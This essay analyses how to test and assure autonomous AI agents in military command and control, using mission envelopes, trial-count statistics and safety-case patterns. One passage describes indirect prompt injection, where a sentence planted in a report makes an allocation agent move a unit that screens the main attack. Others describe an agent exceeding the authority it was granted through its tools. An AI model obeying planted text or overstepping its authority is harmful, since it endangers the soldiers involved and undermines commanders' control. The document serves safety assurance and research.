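# Bounded mission envelopes: limiting what must be proved about autonomous AI in safety-critical command

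## Mission envelopes, command roles and assurance cases

A bounded mission envelope is a declared limit on the role, conditions, actions and authority within which people trust an AI agent to operate. Someone has claimed that the agent behaves acceptably within this limit and has offered evidence for that claim. The agent should not operate outside the limit, where no such claim exists. The idea is part of testing autonomous systems for settings where mistakes can kill people. It helps because testers cannot at present produce enough evidence that an agent behaves acceptably in every situation it may meet, whereas a claim about one job under stated conditions requires less evidence.

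An agent at the headquarters of a military theatre might read readiness reports and logistics feeds, track which units are fit and free, and propose reassignments to the commander. Its mission envelope lets it move a maintenance unit from one support area to another without asking, but forbids it to move a unit that is screening the main effort, which means keeping watch for the force on whose success the operation depends. Sending a repair company to the wrong depot delays some vehicles by a day, while moving the screen an hour before the main effort goes in exposes that force when it is most vulnerable. The envelope records this difference because the two orders may look nearly identical in the agent's software, where each consists of a unit, an old location and a new one.

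This illustrative case adapts a force-allocation scenario from *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), which uses the scenario to show how agents strain existing test methods. The agent in the original only proposes moves. Here it can also commit some of them, so that the example contains a real line of authority.

### Command and control

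Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority by a designated commander over the forces assigned to a mission. The US military's definition includes the staff, equipment, communications and procedures the commander uses. Richard and colleagues distinguish command, which is setting intent and initial conditions, from control, which is modifying those conditions as events unfold. A commander's decision that one brigade is the main effort and must have a screen is command, while moving a repair company because a road has flooded is control. The agent in the example has a small share of the control and none of the command, at least formally.

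Authority in a headquarters comes from more than giving orders. Richard and colleagues use a scheme by David Alberts and Richard Hayes, which describes any command and control arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. Introducing an agent tends to change all three, often without anyone having decided that it should. If an allocation agent queries one logistics feed and ignores another, it partly determines what the commander will know, and so what the commander can sensibly decide, without issuing any order. Even an agent that only advises therefore holds some decision rights. A list of forbidden orders is the part of an envelope that people think of first, but it is incomplete on its own.

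Testing is also hard in C2. Information from many connected sensors arrives incomplete, an adversary tries to corrupt it, and errors have consequences in real time. Human operators then interpret the output, and the result depends on how much they rely on the machine, which varies.

### Model, agent and deployed system

"The AI" can mean the model, the agent or the deployed system, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to another. The model is the trained system that interprets text or data, reasons and selects actions. The agent is the model together with the memory, tools and control loop that let it pursue a goal over many steps. The deployed system consists of one or more agents, the people who work with them, and the organisation around both.

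The same model could be used in both an office chatbot and the allocation agent. It becomes the allocation agent when engineers connect it to the readiness database, give it notes that persist between sessions, and supply a function that issues movement orders. The deployed system also includes the watch officer who approves the agent's proposals and the relief who inherits its notes at the end of the shift. A model that answers every question about doctrine correctly may still call the wrong function when it runs as an agent. Even if the agent does well in a test rig, it may perform badly in a headquarters where officers have started to approve its proposals by habit.

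An envelope has to describe the agent in its deployed role, since the model alone has neither a role nor any authority. Here Richard and colleagues make a point that seems to me the most useful in their treatment of the scenario

The system can exercise any authority its tools allow, whether or not a commander granted it. If the movement function accepts any unit's name, the allocation agent can move the screen regardless of the written order. This mismatch can go unnoticed until the agent exceeds the authority it was granted.

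### Assurance cases and their weak part

An assurance case consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument linking the evidence to the claims. When the claims concern safety, engineers call it a safety case.

Suppose the claim is that the allocation agent will not move a screening unit, and testers run it through 500 simulated planning cycles without seeing it do so. (The numbers are invented.) Assume those cycles are independent draws from the same process that will run in the field. An agent that makes the bad move with probability *p* per cycle passes all 500 cycles with probability (1 − *p*)^500, which falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 0.006. The testers can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 0.6 per cent per cycle. At that rate, an agent that reviewed the allocation every hour could still move a screening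 unit about once a week.

Five hundred clean runs are thin evidence, then, even on generous assumptions. More runs would fix that. They would not fix the "if", which is the argument, and which has several ways of being false:

- The article may differ. After a month in service the agent carries notes from earlier watches that the tested copy never had, although no software version has changed.
- The conditions may differ. The agent chooses which sources to query, so part of its input comes into being only as it runs, and an enemy may have tampered with it.
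- The sampled cases may not stand for the rest. Testers who sort cases by type could put both orders in a single class, "unit reassignment", and try only the maintenance move.
- The measure may miss the failure. A test that scores the final list of assignments will pass a run in which the agent moved the screen away and then moved it back.

This is why Richard and colleagues call the argument the weak link for agents. The claim still makes sense and the test records are still accurate, but the records no longer support the claim in the way established methods assume. A reviewer checking paperwork could easily overlook this, since every requirement has a test result beside it. Richard and colleagues inferred the problem from how agents work and how test methods are written, and they ran no trials to measure how large the effect is. For persistent memory, at least, the effect is probably not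 always negligible.

Narrowing the claim changes the evidence needed to support it. Suppose a check outside the model refuses any movement order for a unit that is not on a list of maintenance units. The claim about the screen then depends much less on the 500 clean runs and much more on whether the check works and the list is right. Engineers have long experience with establishing whether such a check works, but it is harder to be sure of the list. If the commander assigned a maintenance company to screening duty this morning, the company would still be on the list, and the check would not block an order to move it. The envelope makes the claim easier to support, but someone has to keep the list current.

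### From the flight envelope to the mission envelope

The term "envelope" comes from aviation, where an aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. Outside that range, the wing may stall or the structure may fail. Physics determines the boundary, and engineers can express it in a few measured quantities.

Weapons have had similar operating limits for decades. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, which date from the 1970s and defend ships against incoming threats. Operators set minimum and maximum values for features such as speed and angle of approach. Once activated, the gun searches for, tracks and engages whatever matches, while people supervise and can disable it. It will also destroy a friendly object that matches, so badly set limits can lead to a wrong action that is still within bounds.

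Schraagen argues from cases like this that autonomy in machines is always bounded autonomy, a term he adapts from Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", and that the bounds are what make human control over military systems possible. NATO's definition of autonomy also implies bounds, since it describes a system functioning "within parameters established by programming".

As a basis for testing, the idea is most developed in automated driving. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions, such as certain classes of road, weather and speed, for which engineers design an automated function. Developers state what the vehicle must be able to do within that domain and sample test scenarios from it. They can then say how much of the declared domain their tests covered, which would be impossible for driving in general.

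Richard and colleagues carry this over to military agents. Their first assurance claim, C1.1, is that "the agent is trusted for a delimited C2 role and context". Their paper, a review from the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, is based on published test practices and a dozen interviews rather than a field trial, and they say that methods from other industries remain untested in command. They also doubt that the transfer will be easy. A driving domain is fairly easy to state in advance. A mission envelope is harder because it includes authority, which no instrument measures, and because an opponent in war has a strong incentive to push the agent into conditions that nobody declared.

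A more basic worry is that an envelope drawn tightly around the test conditions would yield a well-supported claim that is of no use to a commander, because the war would take place outside the envelope. Schraagen quotes the observation that one can demonstrate almost anything if the conditions are idealised enough. He also cites the view that AI depends on large-scale data and stable collective judgements, both of which are scarce in war. The value of bounded envelopes in C2 depends largely on whether some roles are narrow enough to test and still worth handing over to AI. Moving maintenance units between support areas is a plausible candidate, while advising on targets is a much harder one.

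### Agent Network

The United States has chosen to start with targeting. In June 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network, a project to build AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The regional commands for the Pacific, Europe and the south of the Americas are partners. The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, and states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

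As a mission envelope, that last statement is incomplete. It rules out two actions and reserves the decision for a commander, but the announcement does not specify the operating conditions, the actions that the agents may take, or the standard that they must pass. A press release would not normally include these details, and a classified test plan may contain them all. The exclusion also does not cover the influence of an agent that advises. An agent that decides which findings reach a commander as options shapes the choice of target, even if it does not select one.

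The project's breadth makes a single envelope implausible. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the work, says it runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A planning agent that works over weeks and a targeting agent that works in seconds would need different limits and evidence. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists military decision-making and predictive targeting as the first uses, with agents available over a common network so that units need not build their own tools. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) noted at the launch that concerns persisted about the power and governance of software agents.

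Later news says more about the suppliers and the setting than about how well the agents perform. Wheatley (2026), in *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI*, reported in November that Lumbra, which underpins the project along with Palantir, had raised $25 million. One component of Lumbra's platform benchmarks agents before deployment, enforces policies and keeps evaluating each agent in service. These are the right functions to have, but a description of them does not yet show that they catch problems.

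The pace of the surrounding operations gives some idea of how many decisions humans would have to review. Palantir also supplies the Maven Smart System, which fuses intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. These figures don't measure Agent Network's performance, but a promise that commanders will remain in charge of every decision is harder to keep at 340 targets a day than at ten.

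Army Cyber Command is deciding task by task how much authority to give AI agents. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, describes staff who watch agents at work and decide, daily and weekly, which tasks an agent might do alone and which a person should check. For now a person remains in the loop on all of them, and the command intends to widen the agents' autonomy as they demonstrate their abilities. Watching an agent do a task well provides evidence, but whether that evidence justifies leaving the agent alone with the task next month depends on the same condition that applied to the 500 simulated cycles.

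## Why claims about a whole system outrun the evidence

The 500 clean cycles in the earlier example could not rule out a forbidden move about once a week. More clean cycles would lower that figure, but ruling out very rare failures would take more cycles than anyone can run. This statistical limit applies to any system. With agents, testers also have less reason to assume that the cases they tried represent the ones they did not, and running more cycles does not solve that problem.

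### How many clean trials a claim needs

The calculation behind those 500 cycles also runs the other way, from a target rate *p* to the number of clean, independent trials *n* that a tester needs. For 95 per cent confidence, *n* must be large enough that

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and solving for the smallest such *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester divides ln(0.05), which is −2.99573, by ln(0.9999), which is −0.000100005. The result is 29,955.8, so the tester needs 29,956 trials. When *p* is small, the formula is roughly 3/*p*, so a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

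The agent has to complete all 29,956 trials without a failure. If it fails once and nobody changes it, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials with no second failure. If engineers repair the fault, they have a new agent, and strictly the count starts again. Even an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would by chance fail at least once in 29,956 trials about a quarter of the time.

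The allocation agent reviews the force every hour, so 29,956 cycles would take nearly three and a half years of service. If a simulated cycle takes ten minutes, a hundred copies of the agent running in parallel would finish in about two days. The number of cycles alone therefore does not rule out testing for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

A claim about every situation is much harder to support, because the overall failure rate is an average over the mix of situations in the trials. Suppose a unit is screening an imminent attack in one cycle out of 1,000. The 29,956 cycles then include about 30 such moments, and 30 clean trials bound the failure rate in those moments at only about 10 per cent. An agent that moved the screen in nearly one in ten of those moments could have passed the whole test. Testers can add more of these moments once they have thought of them, but a system-wide claim also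 covers rare situations that nobody thought of.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. Software that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

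That calculation treats the software as a black box, tested under real operating conditions, with the same probability of failure on every input. Assuming a constant probability is generous, because if the probability changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission, which takes even more testing, as Butler and Finelli point out in a footnote. This matters more for an agent that accumulates notes than it did for a flight controller, since the notes can change how likely the agent is to fail as the mission goes on.

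They also examined two ways to reduce the testing needed. The first is to extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as engineers remove bugs. In one experiment the rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the same trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. The gain depends on the versions failing independently, but when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

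Butler and Finelli found one exception. Enough testing may be feasible for a system that receives inputs slowly and that testers can run much faster than real time. They calculated that a system receiving one input a month would need 16 days of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. They were not hopeful, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone must also decide whether each answer is right. An allocation agent in a headquarters would receive inputs slowly enough, but nobody can judge a proposed reallocation of forces in a tenth of a second.

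Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence. They found that arguments from redundancy and good engineering practice, like those from testing and extrapolation, each reach a limit as the requirement tightens. Combining them supports a stronger claim, but often one still several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. They assume that a safety requirement should be a number and should be demonstrated before the system enters service. Some engineers they respect reject this assumption for design faults, and would rather demand better practices without putting a probability on the result.

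In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after two decades and judged that the basic message still held. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether to trust the simulation and the oracle (the independent standard for judging whether behaviour in a test is acceptable). They also complained that other writers credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when they had never set one. What testers can show depends on the system, the kinds of evidence available and the money.

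The best-known figure of this kind concerns cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, found that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. Its figure of 275 million miles comes from the formula above. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that this is how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

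The calculation assumes that every mile is an independent trial with the same risk and that the car never changes. Real miles differ in risk, and manufacturers update their software. A contributor to a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, conceded that such assumptions are normally wrong, but argued that if the evidence does not support a claim even under them, the claim is certainly too optimistic. The figure of 29,956 trials is a best case in the same sense, at least for anyone who relies on testing alone.

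Testing alone could not justify flying a new airliner, so aircraft makers also rely on prior confidence in the design, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. With no other information, *n* hours without a failure give only about even odds of another *n* hours without one. If engineers are already 95 per cent confident that the design contains no relevant fault, the same test makes another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. With that confidence, 10,000 hours of testing could support the 100,000 safe hours a new fleet might need in its first year, and that year's service supplies evidence for the second.

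The tenfold gain depends on understanding why the system works. Engineers who build a flight controller can explain why it works and check that explanation, but they can't do this for a neural network because its behaviour comes from training. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore doubt that systems containing a neural network qualify for the gain, so the argument for an agent has to rely more on the test sample than the argument for an aircraft does.

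### What testers assume about a sample

How much testers can conclude from the sample depends on what they may assume about the system. To find out what they do assume, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mainly from defence ministries, testing agencies and advisory bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage of a system's life and against what criterion. They then worked out what each method requires of the system being tested, and compared those requirements with seven properties of agents, such as persistent memory and the ability to choose sources. Interviews with people they knew in testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy helped them interpret the documents.

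They arrived at eight assumptions in four clusters:

| Cluster | What testers assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide the relevant behaviour into classes and sample from each |
| Specifiability | They can specify the system's inputs when they design the test |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms stays fixed after deployment |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process |
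| Stability | Test evidence holds until someone declares a change to the system |
| Stability | The system keeps the objective it had when they designed the test |
| Composability | A component's behaviour in isolation is a guide to its behaviour in the assembly |
| Supervisability | A human operator understands the system and has the authority and time to intervene |

Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken all eight. The number 240 may make this sound more empirical than it is, because it counts practices they read about. They inferred the strain on those practices. The documents they reviewed are public and come mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, so a classified programme may already have solved some of these problems. Such documents mostly describe formal frameworks and contain little of the unwritten craft of people who run test ranges. The review is good evidence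 of what published methods assume, but much weaker evidence of how often test results mislead.

Memory, connected tools and teams of agents raise separate problems once a system is in service. Three of the other assumptions must hold for 29,956 trials to be meaningful even on the day of the test.

### Two reassignments in one class

Testers cannot try every input, so they group inputs that should produce the same kind of behaviour and try one or a few from each group, a method called equivalence partitioning. For a program that charges a late fee after 30 days, 5 days and 12 days belong in the same group. A tester would also try 30 and 31, since errors tend to occur at the boundaries between groups. A few cases can stand for thousands because the program applies the same rule to every input in a group.

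If testers partition orders by type, the allocation agent's two orders, the maintenance move and the removal of the screen, can end up in one class. If the testers then happen to sample the maintenance move, the record shows a pass for unit reassignment.

Testers who know about the screen should fix this by splitting the class. They would make the same mistake with ordinary software if their classes ignored the consequences of an action, but with agents it is harder to find all the splits that matter. The danger depends on how the order relates to the plan and the time, so testers cannot find it by inspecting the order alone. They can list the units and the data feeds, but not every reallocation that the agent might build from them. In a hypothetical case with 40 units and 12 areas, there are 440 possible single moves and about 16 trillion ordered sequences of five moves.

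Even if testers split an agent's cases into the right classes, a pass on one member of a class is weaker evidence about the others than they are used to. The late-fee program treats 5 days and 12 days alike because one line of code handles both, but no such line makes an agent treat two screening units alike. The agent may read a different report before each decision, or try a different tool first, and after that the two cases have little in common.

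### Inputs that the agent chooses

Test designers usually list a system's inputs in advance, with the format and permitted range of each, but they cannot complete that list for an agent that chooses its own sources.

The common experiment of varying one input is hard to interpret when an agent chooses its own sources. If testers run the allocation agent with a good logistics feed and then a degraded one, the agent may respond to the degraded feed by turning to a radio log it otherwise ignores, and its proposals may get worse. The feed or the radio log may have caused the decline, and the testers cannot easily tell which because changing the feed also changed the agent's choice of sources. Richard and colleagues describe a maritime case in which an agent decides which ships' sensors to query based on where it judges the picture to have gaps. The completeness of the picture then depends partly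 on the system being tested.

Retrieved text can also act as an instruction. An attacker who plants a sentence in a report may get the agent to obey it, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. Checking the report's format does not help, because the planted sentence can be well formed.

This is a serious problem for the trial count because the formula works when test inputs and field inputs come from the same distribution, and an enemy does not choose inputs at random. If one planted sentence reliably makes the agent move a screening unit, the failure rate may be close to zero in tests without that sentence, while the enemy controls the rate in the field by deciding how often to plant it.

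### Trials that do not repeat

An agent can take different steps each time it attempts the same task. This alone does not invalidate the formula, which already treats each trial as random. But passing a scenario once is poor evidence that the agent will pass it again, and testers have to separate variation between attempts from variation between tasks.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much results vary between attempts at the same task. It ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software faults, with three models, two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two settings for randomness. Across the resulting 60,000 attempts, the gap between an agent's best and worst complete runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because the computing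 hardware and software also introduce small differences. Attempts often diverged within the first few per cent of the text, and the agents then followed different strategies.

One of these agents solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9 per cent at least once but only 15.5 per cent all five times. If it had had the same 34.4 per cent chance on every task, it would have solved about 0.5 per cent all five times. The actual figure is far higher because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves many others.

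Those differences between tasks limit how much testers can learn from repetition. Suppose testers run 300 scenarios 100 times each, for a total of 30,000 trials, and half the variation in outcomes is between scenarios. The standard correction for an average rate divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 600 independent trials. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that testers report this share of variation, called the intraclass correlation, and finds that stability varies with task difficulty and model ability. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the sampling error for averages of this kind.

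An agent's average score can stay steady across repeated runs even when its results on individual cases change. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, the average success rates of two models had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point over three runs, and their ranking never changed. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent whose overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of the 32 test cases behind that score, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 on only some runs.

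Agents seem to be less consistent on harder and longer tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on planning and optimisation. On its 34 hardest problems, an agent solved 11 at least once in three runs, but solved only one all three times. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which uses office software, the same model scored 0 out of 28 on one attempt at a task and 19 on another. These samples are small, and a commander would care about how the agent handles the particular case in front of it rather than its average performance.

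Better models may remove much of the problem. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, at finding the causes of software failures. Luna got 32 to 36 per cent of cases right on some of its three attempts and wrong on others. For Sol the share was 7 to 8 per cent, although the number of cases it solved at least once was only slightly higher than Luna's. This is the best evidence against treating instability as a permanent feature of agents. Consistency also helps testers, because an agent that fails every time is much easier to catch than one that fails now and then.

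None of these studies took place in command and control, and all of them measured failures far more common than 1 in 10,000. They show that passing a task once is weak evidence that an agent will pass it the next time, but they do not show how often an agent would do something dangerous in a headquarters.

### The reply that all testing is selective

A test engineer might answer that nobody has ever tested a complex system exhaustively, and that tests can reveal faults but never prove that none remain. Richard and colleagues accept this, writing that "selectivity is intrinsic" to testing. Aircraft and hospital pumps enter service despite incomplete test coverage, so incomplete coverage alone should not disqualify a system.

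The reply correctly defends testing a selection of cases, but each particular selection still needs its own justification. The tester of the late-fee program can point to the line of code that shows why a test at 5 days also covers 12. A tester of aircraft software can point to a design that other engineers have checked. A tester of an agent mostly has to find out by experiment which cases resemble each other, and those experiments use up trials and need their own justification. More trials cannot provide that justification, because the doubt is about the cases left untested.

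The difficulty grows with the breadth of the claim, so less may be lost than this suggests. In slides for a June 2025 workshop, Strigini (2025) observed that stating a claim in formal probabilistic terms can show it to be outlandish, but that a similar claim, usually a more modest one, could possibly be proved with evidence that still has to be collected. A modest claim about an agent in a headquarters names the job, conditions and actions it covers.

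## What must be shown once the claim is limited to an envelope

"The agent is safe" is a single claim about every situation the agent may meet. Limiting it to an envelope replaces it with at least five claims, because a limit has an inside, an outside and an edge, and an assurance case has to cover all of them. Suppose the allocation agent may make its maintenance moves without asking only while its logistics feeds are less than an hour old and no attack is due within six hours. (The limits are invented.) A commander who relies on that envelope needs reasons to believe that:

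- the envelope fits the role, so that it describes the job as officers actually do it and omits nothing that could make a routine move dangerous;
- the agent's behaviour inside the envelope is acceptable;
- the system detects departures, which are moments when the agent's action or the surrounding conditions lie outside the envelope;
- the fallback is safe, whether the agent stops, takes a smaller role or hands over to an officer;
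- the evidence for all of this still applies to the agent now in service.

Each claim can fail while the other four hold. If the staff bring an attack forward by four hours and nobody updates the plan that the agent reads, the agent may keep moving repair companies in ways that make sense under the old plan, and strip a support area that the attacking force is about to need. This is a failure of detection, and no record of how the agent behaves when it has six hours available would reveal it.

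| | System-wide claim | Claim limited to the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Role and conditions | Any task in any situation | Moving maintenance units, with fresh feeds and no attack within six hours |
| Behaviour | Acceptable everywhere | Harmful moves no more often than a stated rate under those conditions |
| Departures | None, since nothing lies outside the claim | The system notices stale feeds, an approaching attack or a forbidden order |
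| Fallback | One more behaviour to test | The agent stops issuing orders and an officer takes over in time to act |
| Validity | As long as the agent is in use | Until a stated date or change, such as a new model or data source |
| Main evidence | A sample of all situations, which nobody can draw | Samples of the declared conditions, analysis of the gate, staged departures and service records |

The hour before an attack must still be covered when the claim is limited to an envelope. Testers covered it badly under the system-wide claim, with only a handful of sampled cycles. The limited claim relies instead on a check on the attack time and a watch officer, and somebody has to show that both work.

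### Constrained and envelope-constrained claims

Safety engineers already have names for several ways of limiting a claim. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims in them. An absolute claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a purpose. A marginal claim is only that it is at least as safe as an alternative, such as the previous version or the officer it replaced. A constrained claim holds within stated limits, for instance on data sources and users. An envelope-constrained claim adds that the system will detect when it has left those limits and move to a safe state by halting, doing less or handing over to a person.

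The addition matters a great deal for the allocation agent. The constrained claim "The agent moves maintenance units safely while its feeds are fresh" would still be true if the agent did something disastrous every time the feeds went stale. Only the envelope-constrained version gives a commander any assurance about stale feeds.

Lee and colleagues also describe capability-limited claims, which rest on something the system cannot do. These claims are either control-based, relying on a barrier outside the model such as a list of permitted tools, or intrinsic, relying on the model's own inability or refusal. A gate that rejects movement orders for screening units supports a control-based claim. An instruction to the agent to leave screening units alone supports at best an intrinsic claim, because only the model's behaviour enforces it. A mission envelope will usually need several of these types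 at once, which the classification allows.

Lee and colleagues found that the most common claims in the studies they reviewed were conditional ones backed by test results. Authors often left the standard of acceptability vague, for example by claiming a system was no worse than a baseline without saying how safe the baseline was. At most 10 per cent of the studies linked their claims to monitoring in service and to decisions based on it. The collection of studies ends in August 2025, and the reviewers inferred some of the classifications themselves, so the exact share deserves little weight. Still, it suggests that people writing safety cases have put much more work into showing that a system is safe inside its envelope than into dealing with what happens outside it.

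The need to state a scope predates the current interest in agents. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) set out what a safety case for a highly capable general-purpose model should contain, when developers were only beginning to consider writing one. Its scope should describe the system and its intended deployment, list the changes that the case allows and those that require a new case, and give any time limit, assumptions and excluded uses. They expected the scope to be broad, since developers release these models for open-ended use, and thought that developers might have to fall back on separate cases for specific applications. A safety case for a military agent can cover a specific application from the start.

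In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues add that the developer may also have to explain how it will prevent excluded uses. Suppose an officer who trusts the allocation agent starts asking it which enemy depot to hit, because it already has the supply data and answers quickly. The envelope excludes this use on paper, but if nothing in the headquarters prevents it, the agent has in practice taken on a second role for which nobody has offered evidence.

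### Two argument patterns from York

The closest existing model for the five claims is *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York. It provides safety case patterns, which are reusable argument templates that engineers fill in for their own system. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The pattern first splits this into a claim about operation inside the defined context and a claim that the system remains sufficiently safe outside it.

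Engineers must show that they have defined the context properly before they can argue about behaviour inside it. The definition must describe, in enough detail, every feature of the surroundings that could affect safety. For a robot that delivers parcels around an office, "door" is too coarse because a laser sensor may not detect a translucent door, so the definition must include the door's material. For the allocation agent, "unit" is too coarse because the danger of moving a unit depends on its task at the time.

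Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in an open environment such as a city street. Even with a good definition of the context, some scenarios within it will go unidentified, and the system will have no safeguards designed for them. Narrowing the envelope should reduce the number of these scenarios but is unlikely to eliminate them.

For operation outside the context, the pattern requires evidence that the system detects when it is leaving, that it then follows a strategy that minimises risk, and that it stays safe while crossing the boundary in either direction. Crossings are easy to overlook. A ship that can steer itself only in wide channels may keep control for too long as the channel narrows. It may also hand control back to a crew that is not ready while still in a wide channel, where it could have continued safely. An allocation agent creates a similar hazard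 if it returns its task to the watch officer during a shift change, even if the agent has made no error.

SACE covers four of the five claims fairly well. Its activities end when the system enters service, so it largely leaves to others the remaining claim, that the evidence still applies. It also covers individual systems, not the added problems of several autonomous systems working together, and it assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. Its examples include cars, drones, ships and satellites. Applying it to an agent that issues orders inside a headquarters is untested, as Richard and colleagues say of civilian methods generally.

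*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the same York group, places SACE within a larger structure. An ethical argument is at the top, the argument about the whole system is beneath it, and arguments about the AI models are at the bottom. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The model arguments differ according to whether engineers trained the model for one purpose or adapted a general-purpose one. An allocation agent would probably use a general-purpose model, and the developer's tests of that model for dangerous capabilities would reveal little about screening units. Most of the proof would therefore have to come from the system argument.

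That argument can reduce what engineers need to show about the model. Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI component that stabilises a drone. If a monitor prevents unexpectedly large changes of direction from reaching the propellers, the component contributes less to the risk of collision, and the requirements on it may be less demanding. They warn that monitoring is harder when there is no true answer to compare the output with at the time, as with a system that classifies images. Much of the allocation agent's work is hard to monitor for this reason, since a monitor can check the age of a feed but not whether a reallocation was wise.

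The ethical argument helps determine what counts as acceptable behaviour inside the envelope. It covers who benefits from a system and who carries the risk, and it excludes arrangements in which some people carry risk and gain nothing. Hawkins and colleagues also observe that the people who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people exposed to it. In the allocation example, the staff save time while the soldiers behind the screen bear most of the danger. Anyone who states a tolerable failure rate must therefore also name the person who accepted it.

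### A bound on the chance of harm

The claims about behaviour, detection and fallback can be combined in a simple calculation. For one planning cycle, let

- *h* be the chance that the agent does harm while inside the envelope;
- *e* be the chance of a departure;
- *m* be the chance that the system misses a departure when one occurs;
- *f* be the chance that the fallback fails after the system has detected a departure.

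Harm inside the envelope contributes *h*. A departure that the system misses has probability *em*. A departure that the system detects but does not handle safely has probability *e*(1 − *m*)*f*. Many missed departures will do no damage, but nobody knows in advance how many, so the cautious choice is to count every miss and every failed fallback as harm. Adding the three terms gives

P(harm) ≤ *h* + *e*[*m* + (1 − *m*)*f*]

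The bound holds even if the failures are not independent, because *m* refers only to cycles with a departure and *f* only to departures the system has detected. But it requires counting a fallback as failed if the agent does damage before the monitor reacts or if stopping the agent causes damage. A gate that refuses a forbidden order performs detection and fallback in one step.

Suppose *h* is 0.0001, *e* is 0.02, *m* is 0.05 and *f* is 0.01. The bracketed term is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0595. Multiplying it by *e* gives 0.00119, and adding *h* gives 0.00129. For an agent that reviews the force every hour, this is at most about one harmful event every 32 days. Departures account for 92 per cent of the total, although they occur in only one cycle in 50.

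| Invented case | *h* | *e* | *m* | *f* | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00129 |
| Better behaviour inside | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00124 |
| Better detection | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00050 |
| Fewer departures | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00016 |
| Tighter envelope | 0.00005 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00243 |

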